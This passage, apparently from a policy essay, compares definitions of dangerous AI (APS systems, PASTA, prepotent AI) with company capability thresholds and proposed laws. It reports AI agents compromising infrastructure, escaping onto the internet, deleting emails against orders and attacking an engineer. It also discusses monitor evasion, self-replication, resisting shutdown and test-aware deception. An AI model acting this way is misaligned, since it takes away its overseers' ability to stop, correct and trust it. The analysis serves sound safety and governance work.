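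Even forecasters who expect full automation soon don't think it has arrived. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI systems as researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This milestone covers only AI research, whereas PASTA also includes chemistry, medicine and every other field that advances technology.

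### Prepotence

No current system has changed the Earth as much as farming and industry have, so none meets the impact condition yet. But a system can be prepotent before it has done anything, if deploying it would lead to such a change. Evidence about whether people could stop it is therefore more useful than evidence about its impact so far.

So far, people can stop these systems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI did this alone, while its rivals carried on as usual. The definition of prepotence assumes that everyone alive wants to stop the AI, which would make stopping it much easier.

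According to the same report, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power that went to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent over the following week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. Critch's distinction between a system and a technology applies here, because stopping one system does not stop AI as a whole.

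A successful shutdown only shows that people could stop that system at that time. A failed one would be strong evidence of prepotence, but it might come too late to be of use. Researchers would have to look for earlier signs:

- Tests could show whether an AI can copy itself to computers its owners don't control, pay for them and stay hidden.
- Companies and governments could practise finding and switching off every copy of a system, and record how long it takes.
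- Surveys of hospitals, power grids and food suppliers could show how long people would survive without the AI they rely on.

None of these would prove that a system was prepotent, since people might find an untried way to stop it, but they could show that systems were becoming harder to stop.

### Which conditions do current systems meet?

| Condition | Verdict for late 2026 |
|---|---|
| APS: outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | Probably met for persuasion in single conversations, not shown for hacking |
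| APS: automates those tasks almost completely | Too vague to say, because it depends on the size of a task |
| APS: agentic planning | Met |
| APS: understands what power would bring | Probably met, though "reasonable accuracy" has no agreed standard |
| APS: uses that understanding in its plans | Some evidence, on a small scale |
| PASTA: does all the human work of advancing science and technology | Not met |
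| Prepotent: would change the Earth as much as humanity has | Not met so far |
| Prepotent: people could not stop it | Not met |

A single system must meet all the conditions to be an APS system, but the evidence in the table comes from several systems. The chatbots that outdid canvassers may not be the same systems as the agents that can plan a long attack. Anthropic's Mythos models are probably the best candidates, because they have performed well at hacking and one of them was involved in the July incident. The main doubt is whether they are better than the best human hackers at hacking as a whole.

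In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems either didn't plan or weren't strategically aware, and in 2023 Matteucci and colleagues considered most systems low in Property X. Both judgements were reasonable at the time, but they predate agents that work alone for hours. Anyone who denies that the best current systems are APS systems now has to argue mainly that they lack advanced capability.

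If a Mythos model qualifies, the first premise of Carlsmith's argument came true more than 40 years before his deadline. That would be little evidence of how close a catastrophe is, because he deliberately included systems too weak to threaten humanity.

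## Do company policies and laws define AI by its risky features?

Companies that build models like Mythos decide on safeguards using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a model requires extra precautions. Some of these thresholds closely resemble PASTA or parts of the APS definition. But the companies don't use the term "APS system" in these decisions, so calling a Mythos model one would have no practical consequences.

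Google's way of choosing thresholds also resembles what Critch and Krueger attempted in 2020. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each critical level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". Critch and Krueger were looking for "minimum viable existential risks". The resemblance doesn't show that Google took the idea from them, and the documented history is different. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing such policies, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

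### Thresholds for automated research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research.

| Company | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Google, acceleration level | People have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
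| Google, automation level | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to PASTA. Its threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Karnofsky relied on a similar list of industries when he defended his argument against the bottleneck objection. He and Carlsmith both joined Anthropic in 2025, so PASTA could have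 influenced the threshold, but neither the threshold nor its notes mention it.

For now Anthropic tests for this threshold only in AI research, which makes the threshold more like ASARA in practice. Anthropic chose AI research because current systems are probably good at it and progress there is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

Doubling the speed of progress takes more than doubling a year's growth, because growth multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. At double the speed, one year would bring two normal years of growth, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before would correspond to growth of about 65-fold. METR measured progress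 in a different way, but its range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so people can disagree about whether a company has crossed even a numerical threshold.

Google's acceleration level is defined by an effect rather than an ability, so Google can't confirm that a model has reached it until the acceleration has begun. Google tries to get earlier notice by setting "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

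OpenAI's Critical level has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the superhuman research scientist as an early sign and the fivefold speed-up as a late one, and the speed-up has to last for several months. If each generation took four weeks, OpenAI would have built three new generations after twelve weeks and might still be waiting to see whether the speed-up lasted.

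The early sign avoids this delay but is hard to recognise. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 forum post, argues that models are already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI doesn't explain what more a "superhuman research scientist" would have to do. According to the post, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking abilities, but only OpenAI judged its capacity for self-improvement. As a partial remedy for its own models, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them the same kind of access as its internal risk teams.

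Vague thresholds matter most when a model nears one. In July 2026 an OpenAI model found an unknown flaw in the company's software, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), that if this didn't count as Critical for hacking, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article says the threshold may require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

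The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, even if it never plans to release the model. When a Google model reaches one of the research thresholds, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. Google can keep developing the model without that judgement, but it must protect the model from theft.

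Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026 it has presented the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. The same problem arises in Critch's production web, where no company can risk slowing down first, and a better definition of dangerous AI would not solve it.

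### Planning, stealth and access

The companies have separate thresholds for AI that might escape human control. All three thresholds combine some skill, some ability to pursue goals and some understanding of the AI's own situation, though none of the companies uses the term "APS system".

| APS property | Google | OpenAI, highest tier | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Enough to get round basic oversight | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects | Moderate, but with extensive access to sensitive assets |
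| Agentic planning | "Instrumental reasoning" | Carries out detailed plans over long periods | Moderate capacity for goal-directed work |
| Strategic awareness | Discovers and uses details of its own situation | "Nuanced situational awareness" | Enough for subterfuge |

Google introduced its threshold in April 2026 as a "tracked" level, below the critical ones. It applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. To meet the threshold, a model must be able to use what it discovers about its situation, such as where it is running and who is watching it. Carlsmith similarly required a system to use its understanding of power when it makes plans, but he meant power over people in general.

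*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the tracked levels an improvement but notes that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. This is especially important because of the phrase "cannot rule out". The phrase sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a system is safe, but a confident assessor can rule out more than a cautious one.

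OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control is like a much stricter version of an APS system. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, while a model in OpenAI's tier must be superior at most complex projects and able to hide from people monitoring it. OpenAI's examples include gathering resources and expanding its capacity while people try to prevent it, which is power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun a year earlier to study related abilities such as concealing skills, self-replication and preventing shutdown. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

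Few people would dispute that a model that reached a tier this high was dangerous, but the model might already be able to defeat the tests. OpenAI's middle tier partly addresses this problem by covering models that can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring but are only about as capable as a human expert.

Anthropic's threshold departs furthest from Carlsmith's definition, and I think it improves on it in one respect.

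Anthropic's definition applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. The systems need only "moderate" skill at acting autonomously and deceiving people, because a moderately skilled system with extensive access can do more damage than a highly skilled one without it. Carlsmith's definition would miss the moderately skilled system if it didn't outperform the best humans at any powerful task. Anthropic thinks the danger will first arise inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate how its successors are trained or distort the evidence about their safety.

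Anthropic also separates what a system could do from what it would do. The threshold covers systems that could carry out the sabotage if directed to. The developer addresses whether they have any tendency to do so later, when it has to argue that they are safe. Under this approach, a company could fully accept Thorstad's objection that understanding the uses of power doesn't make an agent seize it, and still want evidence about its own model.

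Such arguments for safety are becoming more important than the thresholds. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any leading model continues a certain kind of training, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually resemble the "safety cases" that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants, though it admits that AI is harder to analyse.

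### Can a law wait for the outcome?

None of these thresholds requires a system to be unstoppable by all of humanity, and there is a good legal reason to avoid that condition. Katalina Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, writes as a lawyer with experience at technology companies. She criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction:

1. A ban is useful only if it takes effect before the harm.
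2. If extinction is what makes a system illegal, nobody can establish that it is illegal until people are extinct.
3. By then there is nobody left to enforce the law.
4. The law must therefore prohibit specific features that make extinction possible, and those features must be measurable in advance.

Other laws already work this way. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if no one has broken in. American export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the seller intended.

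Hernández compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons, which uses specific thresholds rather than a ban on "whatever weapons might end humanity". Inspectors look for quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and negotiators set limits for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. For AI, she suggests looking at abilities such as replicating without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically, though she offers these only as illustrations. Replication is also one of the three abilities that Critch and Krueger thought might make an AI prepotent.

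#### Would a ban on prepotent AI work?

A law can act on predictions, so Hernández is too quick to conclude that a law defined by outcome could never apply in time. Prepotence avoids the simplest version of her argument because it concerns what would happen if people deployed a system. A regulator could therefore, in principle, declare a system prepotent before anyone deploys it. Any law that covers a foreseeable risk of catastrophe, as well as the catastrophe itself, could also apply beforehand.

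But someone would have to prove the prediction. If a regulator tried to stop a company from deploying a fast self-replicating machine, the company's experts might testify that people could easily destroy the machines, and the regulator's experts might disagree. Nobody could safely settle the question by experiment, and the theory needed to recognise prepotence in advance doesn't exist yet, so the regulator would probably lose.

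A ban on "misaligned prepotent AI" would be even harder to enforce, since the regulator would also have to show that nobody could survive the results. A rule about replication would be easier to enforce, because the regulator could test in a sealed laboratory whether the machine copies itself, and how fast, without having to predict whether humanity would survive.

This would be harder than the nuclear comparison makes it look. An AI may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas inspection doesn't change the weight of plutonium. Deception also has no standard unit like the kilogram. Hernández's precursors still need tests that give a company's lawyers and the government's lawyers the same result.

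#### The gun ban

One commenter replied that campaigners don't need this much detail. Supporters of the former US assault weapons ban campaigned under that simple phrase, and legislators worked out the specifics. On this view, people can demand a ban on AGI first and define AGI when there is a law to write.

Hernández answered that the gun law worked as a law because it listed specific models, features and magazine sizes. She doesn't object to simple slogans, but when a legislator asks campaigners what they want to prohibit, they need a better answer than "anything that leads to extinction". This seems right, and it means she and the commenter disagree only about how soon the details are needed.

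Another commenter pointed out that many of the features listed in the same law mainly made a gun look military, while some powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The law was precise about the wrong features, and a list of AI features could fail in the same way if legislators chose the ones that were easiest to describe. For example, a ban on AI that expresses a wish to survive would cover a chatbot playing a character in a story but miss an agent that silently copied itself.

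Hernández worries more about loopholes. She expects an AI ban to resemble product safety law, with fines that companies can treat as a cost of doing business. She compares this to multinationals that legally avoid most of their taxes. An AI ban would be useless if companies could avoid 80 percent of it, because one dangerous system may be enough to cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

A reader of Hernández's newsletter who works in Tokyo suggested ambiguous rules instead of precise lines. In his experience, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules ambiguous and punishes companies that follow the text while defeating its purpose. Its published guidance doesn't protect anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith. This approach might work well for AI, where nobody can foresee every route to danger. But it depends on companies believing the authority is competent and honest, and an AI regulator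 would have to earn that reputation while the technology was changing.

### Proxies that go stale

When a law uses a precise, measurable feature as a proxy for what legislators care about, changes in technology can make that proxy inaccurate within a few years. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls this "governance misspecification".

Maas gives the example of American controls on computer exports in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from its adversaries, so it set a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at limiting adversaries' access to computing power.

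Laws on AI can have the same problem because they often use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models they cover. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and software improvements halve the computation needed for a given ability each year (an invented rate). After four years, a developer could produce the same ability with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold, so the law would not cover new models that were just as capable as the ones it was written for.

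Limits based on tests of ability can also become outdated. In 2025, another reader of Hernández's newsletter proposed a ban on training models that have more than a trillion parameters, use more than 10²⁵ operations, or are likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, so the ban would have covered abilities that the public had been using for two years. The reader accepted that the limits might be too strict, but thought overly strict limits were better than extinction.

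A definition based on broad abilities, such as "can automate AI research", will mean roughly the same thing however cheap computation becomes. But broad abilities are harder to measure than computation, and a definition based on them can become outdated when society changes. Carlsmith's standard adjusts to whichever skills bring power at the time, but a court would find it difficult to apply because a model could become illegal without anyone altering it.

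Courts also tend to give undefined terms their ordinary meaning, as Maas notes. A judge who looked up "prepotent" in a dictionary would find something like "very powerful", which would not help the judge decide whether people could stop a system.

### What existing and proposed laws define

The closest thing to a legal version of an APS system is the "long-term planning agent", which Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed regulating in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They mean AI designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have reason to take control of whatever determines its rewards and to keep people from interfering. Safety tests might not reveal this, because the agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They therefore want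 governments to prohibit developers from building the most capable of these agents.

Like Carlsmith's, the definition includes agentic planning. It adds a long time span, which Carlsmith came to consider necessary in 2024. It omits strategic awareness, perhaps because a planner capable enough to be dangerous would have it anyway. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators decide which agents are too capable by estimating the resources needed to build one. This would again make computation a proxy for capability, and the proxy could become outdated.

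A company could also try to avoid the definition by dividing the work among several systems, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive. A law would have to cover the systems in combination. Otherwise, the company could truthfully claim that none of them was a long-term planning agent.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers most of the same features. It lists abilities that may contribute to large-scale risks, including long-term planning, reasoning about oneself, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. Another list covers tendencies, including deception, resistance to changes in one's goals, and power-seeking. The code separates ability from motivation, as Carlsmith does. Developers have to consider these features when they assess risk,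 but no combination of them automatically makes a model illegal.

Hernández says people who helped draft the code told her that successive versions grew weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign it. This account is second-hand, but it fits her warning that companies will influence any definition that might restrict them.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines the catastrophic outcomes it covers but leaves companies to define the risky features. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether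 a model could cause such a catastrophe.

A billion dollars is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and 50 deaths fall far short of extinction. The lower threshold partly avoids Hernández's objection, because people would survive an incident of this size and could learn from it. A developer can also foresee such risks more easily than human extinction. The law is weaker on her other point, because it caps fines at a million dollars per violation.

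Companies now have to work with several definitions of catastrophe at once. In its own policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, with existential threats as an example, and it addresses California's definition in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy the Californian and European rules, and reserves its Preparedness Framework for cases where it goes beyond them. The governance framework uses "loss of control" both for being unable to shut a model down and for a model committing theft or extortion, although an AI could easily commit those crimes while people were still able to switch it off.

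A federal bill comes closest to the kind of ban Hernández had in mind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use.

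That objection isn't decisive, because a precursor has to appear before the danger does. Inspectors care about eight kilograms of plutonium even though it isn't a bomb. But hardly anyone needs plutonium, whereas more than a billion people use AI. A law that banned every system with agentic planning would prohibit ordinary coding assistants, and it might still prohibit them if it covered only systems that also had strategic awareness. The law would then have to rely almost entirely on capability, the vaguest part of the APS definition, to separate dangerous systems from useful ones.

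### A limit on intelligence itself

By contrast, in November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes in general. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal brings back the comparison between human and machine intelligence that Critch, Krueger and Carlsmith had tried to avoid.

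OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to measure it a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 1/4 to the word that actually comes next. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives the right word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. More generally, if a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually appear, its loss and perplexity are:

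loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Lower numbers are better. Pachocki uses such a simple measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a vast amount of text, while other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's own figures, which helps competitors see where the company stands. Under his proposal, each company could commit not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models.

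A general measure such as perplexity has an advantage over a list of dangerous abilities, because nobody has to think of every ability in advance. A limit based on it could restrain a model that was about to become dangerous in a way no legislator had imagined. Such a limit might also last longer than one based on computation, because companies increasingly improve their models by using computation more efficiently, and perplexity would reflect those improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for setting limits but considered it much better than computation alone.

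Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of limits that "evolve", since a company could raise them whenever it was ready to pass them. Whether the limits restrained anyone would depend on who judged the safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and because limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

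Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies measure loss before this stage, so the measurement doesn't reflect anything the model learns during it. Suppose two companies' models have the same loss before reinforcement learning. One company then briefly trains its model to answer questions politely, while the other spends a year training its model to break into computers. The two models would still have the same measured loss, though only the second could attack a power station.

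The incentive towards more reinforcement learning is especially worrying if Carlsmith is right that agentic planning is part of what makes AI dangerous. Training a model only to predict text may give it a lot of knowledge without giving it goals, while training it extensively to complete tasks is likely to make it better at planning. A limit on perplexity could therefore hold back knowledgeable models that don't pursue goals and encourage companies to turn weaker models into more persistent agents.

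## Did the terms catch on, or did they add to the confusion?

The three newer terms are still known mainly to specialists, and the 2026 proposals to limit or ban "superintelligence" use an older word. Some of the ideas behind these terms have spread further under other names.

### One name among dozens

By 2023 there were many terms for advanced AI. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms, including some that few people use. Working out how the terms all relate to one another would mean comparing 2,346 pairs.

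The definitions are spread very unevenly.

| Term | Definitions in Maas's lists |
|---|---|
| AGI | More than 20 |
| Superintelligence | At least 7 |
| Transformative AI | 6 |
| HLMI | 3 |
| Prepotent AI | 1 |
| APS system | 1 |
| PASTA | 1 |

The newer terms may have only one definition each because their original definitions were clear enough, or because too few people used them to disagree about them. The history of "transformative AI" suggests that obscurity is at least part of the reason. Karnofsky gave that term a detailed definition in 2016, but it became popular, and by 2023 it had six definitions. One requires the world economy to grow ten times faster, while another covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

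A term can appear on a list without people using it. Maas expands PASTA as "process-automating science and technology", which differs from Karnofsky's wording. AISafety.info defines APS systems and PASTA in its glossary but leaves out prepotent AI. A guide to asking people when they expect advanced AI mentions all three, but only in a line of further options after discussing the better-known terms.

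The term "APS systems" has the best evidence of real use, since superforecasters, Samotsvety and Carlsmith's reviewers all used it in forecasts. But Open Philanthropy commissioned much of this work, and most of it was a response to Carlsmith's report. Maas notes that misaligned APS systems are sometimes called "MAPS".

The only evidence on whether PASTA caught on is people's impressions. In a 2025 forum discussion, one commenter remembered thinking that PASTA was the right first draft of a workable definition of transformative AI, and expecting it to spread because Karnofsky had proposed it. Instead, people outside Open Philanthropy seemed to have mostly ignored it, which the commenter still found confusing. Another commenter, who was promoting their own acronym, thought this was partly because "PASTA" was rhetorically weak. Although this second commenter was comparing definitions carefully,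 they misread PASTA as a system with a preference for advancing science, when Karnofsky's definition doesn't mention preferences.

"Prepotent" had an enthusiastic early reader. In October 2020, the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* suggested that prepotence might be a more useful property to think about than superintelligence, and urged people working on existential risk to adopt more precise terms. The blogger had assumed that aligning AI with human values would prevent an existential catastrophe, but gave up the assumption after hearing Critch's interview. This was a gain in clarity, but it came mostly from Critch's point that many well-aligned systems could still do terrible harm together, which he could have made without the word "prepotent."

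The word "prepotent" may itself have been an obstacle. Critch's interviewer had never heard it before he read ARCHES, and Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he chose it partly because it wasn't common. An uncommon word has few associations for people to argue about, but it also gives newcomers no clue to its meaning. Even people who use the word can misunderstand it. One forum commenter thought a "prepotent AGI" would have to surpass people morally, but the definition requires neither general intelligence nor good morals.

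### What the coiners wrote next

Karnofsky kept the older term "transformative AI" alongside PASTA. He used it in the title of the post that introduced PASTA, and presented PASTA as one kind of AI that could be transformative. Anthropic has a similar threshold but doesn't call it PASTA.

Critch kept the method of ARCHES but changed the vocabulary. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classified "societal-scale risks" from AI by asking who was responsible for them. Its questions resemble those Critch and Krueger had asked about misaligned prepotent AI.

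| ARCHES, 2020 | TASRA, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Did a single team develop the AI? | Is one group mainly accountable for creating it? |
| Did the team realise that it was or would become prepotent? | Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? |
| Did they realise that it was or would become unsurvivable? | Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? |
| Did they permit its deployment? | Did they intend it to harm anyone? |

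TASRA adds a fifth question, about whether the creators were acting for a state. It also replaces prepotence with "major impact" and unsurvivability with "substantial risk". These broader terms suit a subject that includes harms people can reverse. One of Critch and Russell's examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People then undid the damage. No prepotent AI was involved, but nobody in particular was responsible, which was the feature Critch had worried about most.

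Critch and Russell also retell the story of the production web, in which people end up "unable to stop" the automated companies. This sounds like prepotence, but the story doesn't use the word. In the best case, people manage to shut the web down, but doing so causes decades of hardship and possibly famine. The original definition of prepotence was unclear about machines that people can stop only by seriously harming themselves. Because the story leaves out the term, Critch and Russell don't have to decide whether the web qualifies.

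Critch seems to have campaigned harder to rename the risk than the AI. In an undated forum comment, he wrote that he had spent about five years promoting "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" ("x" for "existential") as replacements for "long-term AI risk" and "long-term AI safety". He thought existential risk was not a distant problem that people could put off. He also considered "AI safety" a euphemism when people used it to mean preventing extinction. In his 2020 interview, he had complained that some colleagues didn't count preventing self-driving car crashes as AI safety.

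One phrase that Critch used in that interview, "societal scale risk", did reach a large audience. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that placed extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Krueger initiated the statement, though this doesn't prove that the phrase came from his work with Critch. The statement refers only to "AI", so its signatories could agree that the danger deserved attention without agreeing on which systems would be dangerous.

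By October 2024 Critch was forecasting AGI. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving the following year and an 80 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029. He also gave a roughly 35 percent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. Using the familiar term let readers compare his dates with many other people's, which would have been hard with "prepotent AI" because hardly anyone had published a date for it.

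Krueger changed his vocabulary even more. In September 2025 he started a blog called "The Real AI", by which he meant the future AI that he expects to cause human extinction, not the chatbots that most people now call AI. In 2021 Carlsmith had used "*real* AI" as a joke about how vaguely people talked about AGI.

In evidence to Canadian members of parliament, Krueger spoke of "superintelligent AI", which he defined as AI that would be much smarter than people in every area and could do anything people can do, including physical work, but better, faster and more cheaply. In 2020 he and Critch had warned against starting from superintelligence, but his evidence still reflected the concerns behind ARCHES. He told the politicians to expect superintelligent AI to replace people throughout society and to make political decisions too quickly for people to take part, even if companies kept control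 of it at first.

He didn't explain why he preferred the older word, but he pointed out that AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. Evitable, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, aims to end what it calls the "reckless race to develop superintelligence". Someone who wants to stop companies from doing something has good reason to use the companies' own term for it, as Maas argued about "AGI". ARCHES, by contrast, was meant to help researchers notice dangers that might arrive before superintelligence.

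Krueger (2026) also uses "rogue AI", and in *Rogue AI is already here* applies it to AI that already exists. The examples include an agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and another that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. One definition of rogue AI in Maas's lists requires behaviour that could be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, and deleting emails clearly doesn't meet it. The looser use makes the danger easier to picture, but it also makes it easy to take evidence that an agent disobeyed its owner and draw conclusions about AI that could overpower everyone.

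### New names kept coming

Other people went on inventing terms, often for reasons much like those of Critch, Carlsmith and Karnofsky.

- "Uncontrollable AI", which AISafety.info includes in its glossary, can get around or counter anything people do to correct its decisions or restrict its influence.
- "Powerful AI" is the name that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to "AGI", which he thinks is overhyped, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* He means, roughly, AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks.
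- "Top-expert-dominating AI", a milestone used by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- "Self-sufficient AI", a term associated with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, no longer needs people to supply its energy, chips or anything else.
- An "outcome influencing system", suggested by the forum commenter who disliked the name PASTA, is anything that has preferences about outcomes and some ability to bring them about.

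Uncontrollable AI is the closest of these to prepotent AI, and its name is much easier to understand. But a computer worm that nobody could remove from the internet might be uncontrollable without changing the Earth enough to be prepotent, and a prepotent AI might still let people correct some of its decisions.

"Powerful AI" creates a different problem, because "prepotent" literally means "very powerful" and an outsider might reasonably assume that the two terms mean the same thing. Amodei's "powerful AI" describes only what an AI can do, while Critch and Krueger's "prepotent AI" depends on whether people can stop it.

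The term "outcome influencing system" is too general to pick out dangerous AI. Its inventor gives the example of two brothers who run a carpentry business. Each brother at work is an outcome influencing system, and so is the business. Such a broad term might help someone compare AI with companies, but a regulator would need another term for the dangerous systems.

People also invent names because they don't know, or don't like, the ones that already exist. One forum user wanted a word for AI that keeps learning and pursues its own goals, because "AGI" could also mean existing chatbots. The user listed about ten candidates, including "parahuman AGI", "sapient AI" and "artificial individuals", found something wrong with each, and settled on "superhuman entities". The list didn't include "APS system", although agentic planning covers part of what the user wanted.

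### From strategic awareness to situational awareness

The names for parts of a definition can also change. Carlsmith acknowledged that his term "strategic awareness" was closely related to "big-picture strategic awareness", a phrase used by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carlsmith used his term to mean an understanding of what power over people would bring, but Matteucci and colleagues dropped that requirement when they credited Gato with strategic awareness.

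OpenAI's and Google's thresholds instead concern situational awareness, or what a model knows about its own situation. The meaning has clearly changed because the companies were asking a different question, not because anyone redefined Carlsmith's term. Carlsmith wanted to know whether a system could see what it would gain by taking power. The companies rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe, so they need to know whether it can tell that it is being tested.

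Some knowledge counts as both, such as knowing what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off.

Suppose an AI that buys parts for a manufacturer works out that it could make other companies do what it wants by controlling the only supplier of one component. If it uses this insight in its plans, it shows a form of strategic awareness, even if it doesn't know that it is an AI or that engineers sometimes test it. A test of situational awareness could miss this, and anyone who treated "strategic awareness" and "situational awareness" as synonyms might be wrongly reassured that the system didn't understand power.

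### Is it better to be vague or unknown?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that people should largely stop using "AGI". She thinks the term was useful when AI was narrow, because it pointed to something much more general and capable, and the details hardly mattered. She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but spreads out around you once you are inside.

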